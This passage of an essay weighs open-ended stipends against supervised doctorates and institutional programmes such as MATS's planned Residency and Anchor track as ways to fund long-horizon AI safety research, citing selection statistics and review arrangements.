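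Supporters of open-ended stipends doubt that many doctorates work like this. A student in a machine learning group has to publish, and the quickest way is to extend the group's existing work. To explore freely, the student would have to ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their supervisor. Two supporters went through a list of academics willing to supervise doctorates on the worst risks from AI, and each thought no more than a handful would suit exploratory work. They were more hopeful about mathematics and philosophy departments. They also objected that a fellowship for such students asked for a technical specification of the research, although it required only a one-page progress report each year.

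The sceptics' point about access to models holds for some subjects but not others. Someone who studies whether leading models deceive their users needs those models, while a theorist like Wentworth can work without them for years. Mentors and feedback matter in both cases, and on this the experience of independent researchers mostly supports the sceptics. Isolation seems to have hurt Möhn, while Wentworth had detailed criticism to respond to, which most newcomers lack.

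Supporters want to find approaches that no adviser or mentor yet believes in, and they have a good case that a chain of trust is poor at finding them. The study of Japanese scientists also gives them some support, since assistant professors did more novel work on an unconditional allowance than on competitive grants. But those scientists had jobs and colleagues, so the result is stronger evidence for freedom within an institution than for a stipend to work alone.

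Choosing the recipients would be difficult too. *MATS fellow selection* reports that, across three cohorts, information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. These figures cover only the people MATS admitted, which makes any link between applications and ratings look weaker. Still, a fund that awarded three years of money based on an application would make many mistakes. It could instead have people complete a mentored programme first, then give the best of them several years of funding with no set topic. Some would pick up their mentors' assumptions, which supporters want to avoid, but they would also know enough people to get help.

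MATS is about to try something similar with experienced researchers. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes a Residency that will pay up to 30 people a year between $155,000 and $285,000 each to pursue their own agendas for 6 to 24 months. The Anchor track, described in MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*, is meant for independent researchers who need one to two years and the support of an institution. Residents will have offices, advisers and as much computing power as MATS thinks their research needs.

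How free residents will be depends on the reviews. Residents must submit evidence of progress about every 12 weeks, and MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard* lists a "recommendation on continued support" among what advisers may provide. If a weak quarter can end the funding, residents could be able to count on support for no longer than fellows in the main programme. If the reviews serve mainly as advice, the Anchor track will be the closest thing the field has to long, independent and well-supported research. MATS plans to make its first offers in late December 2026, and the first residents will start early in 2027.
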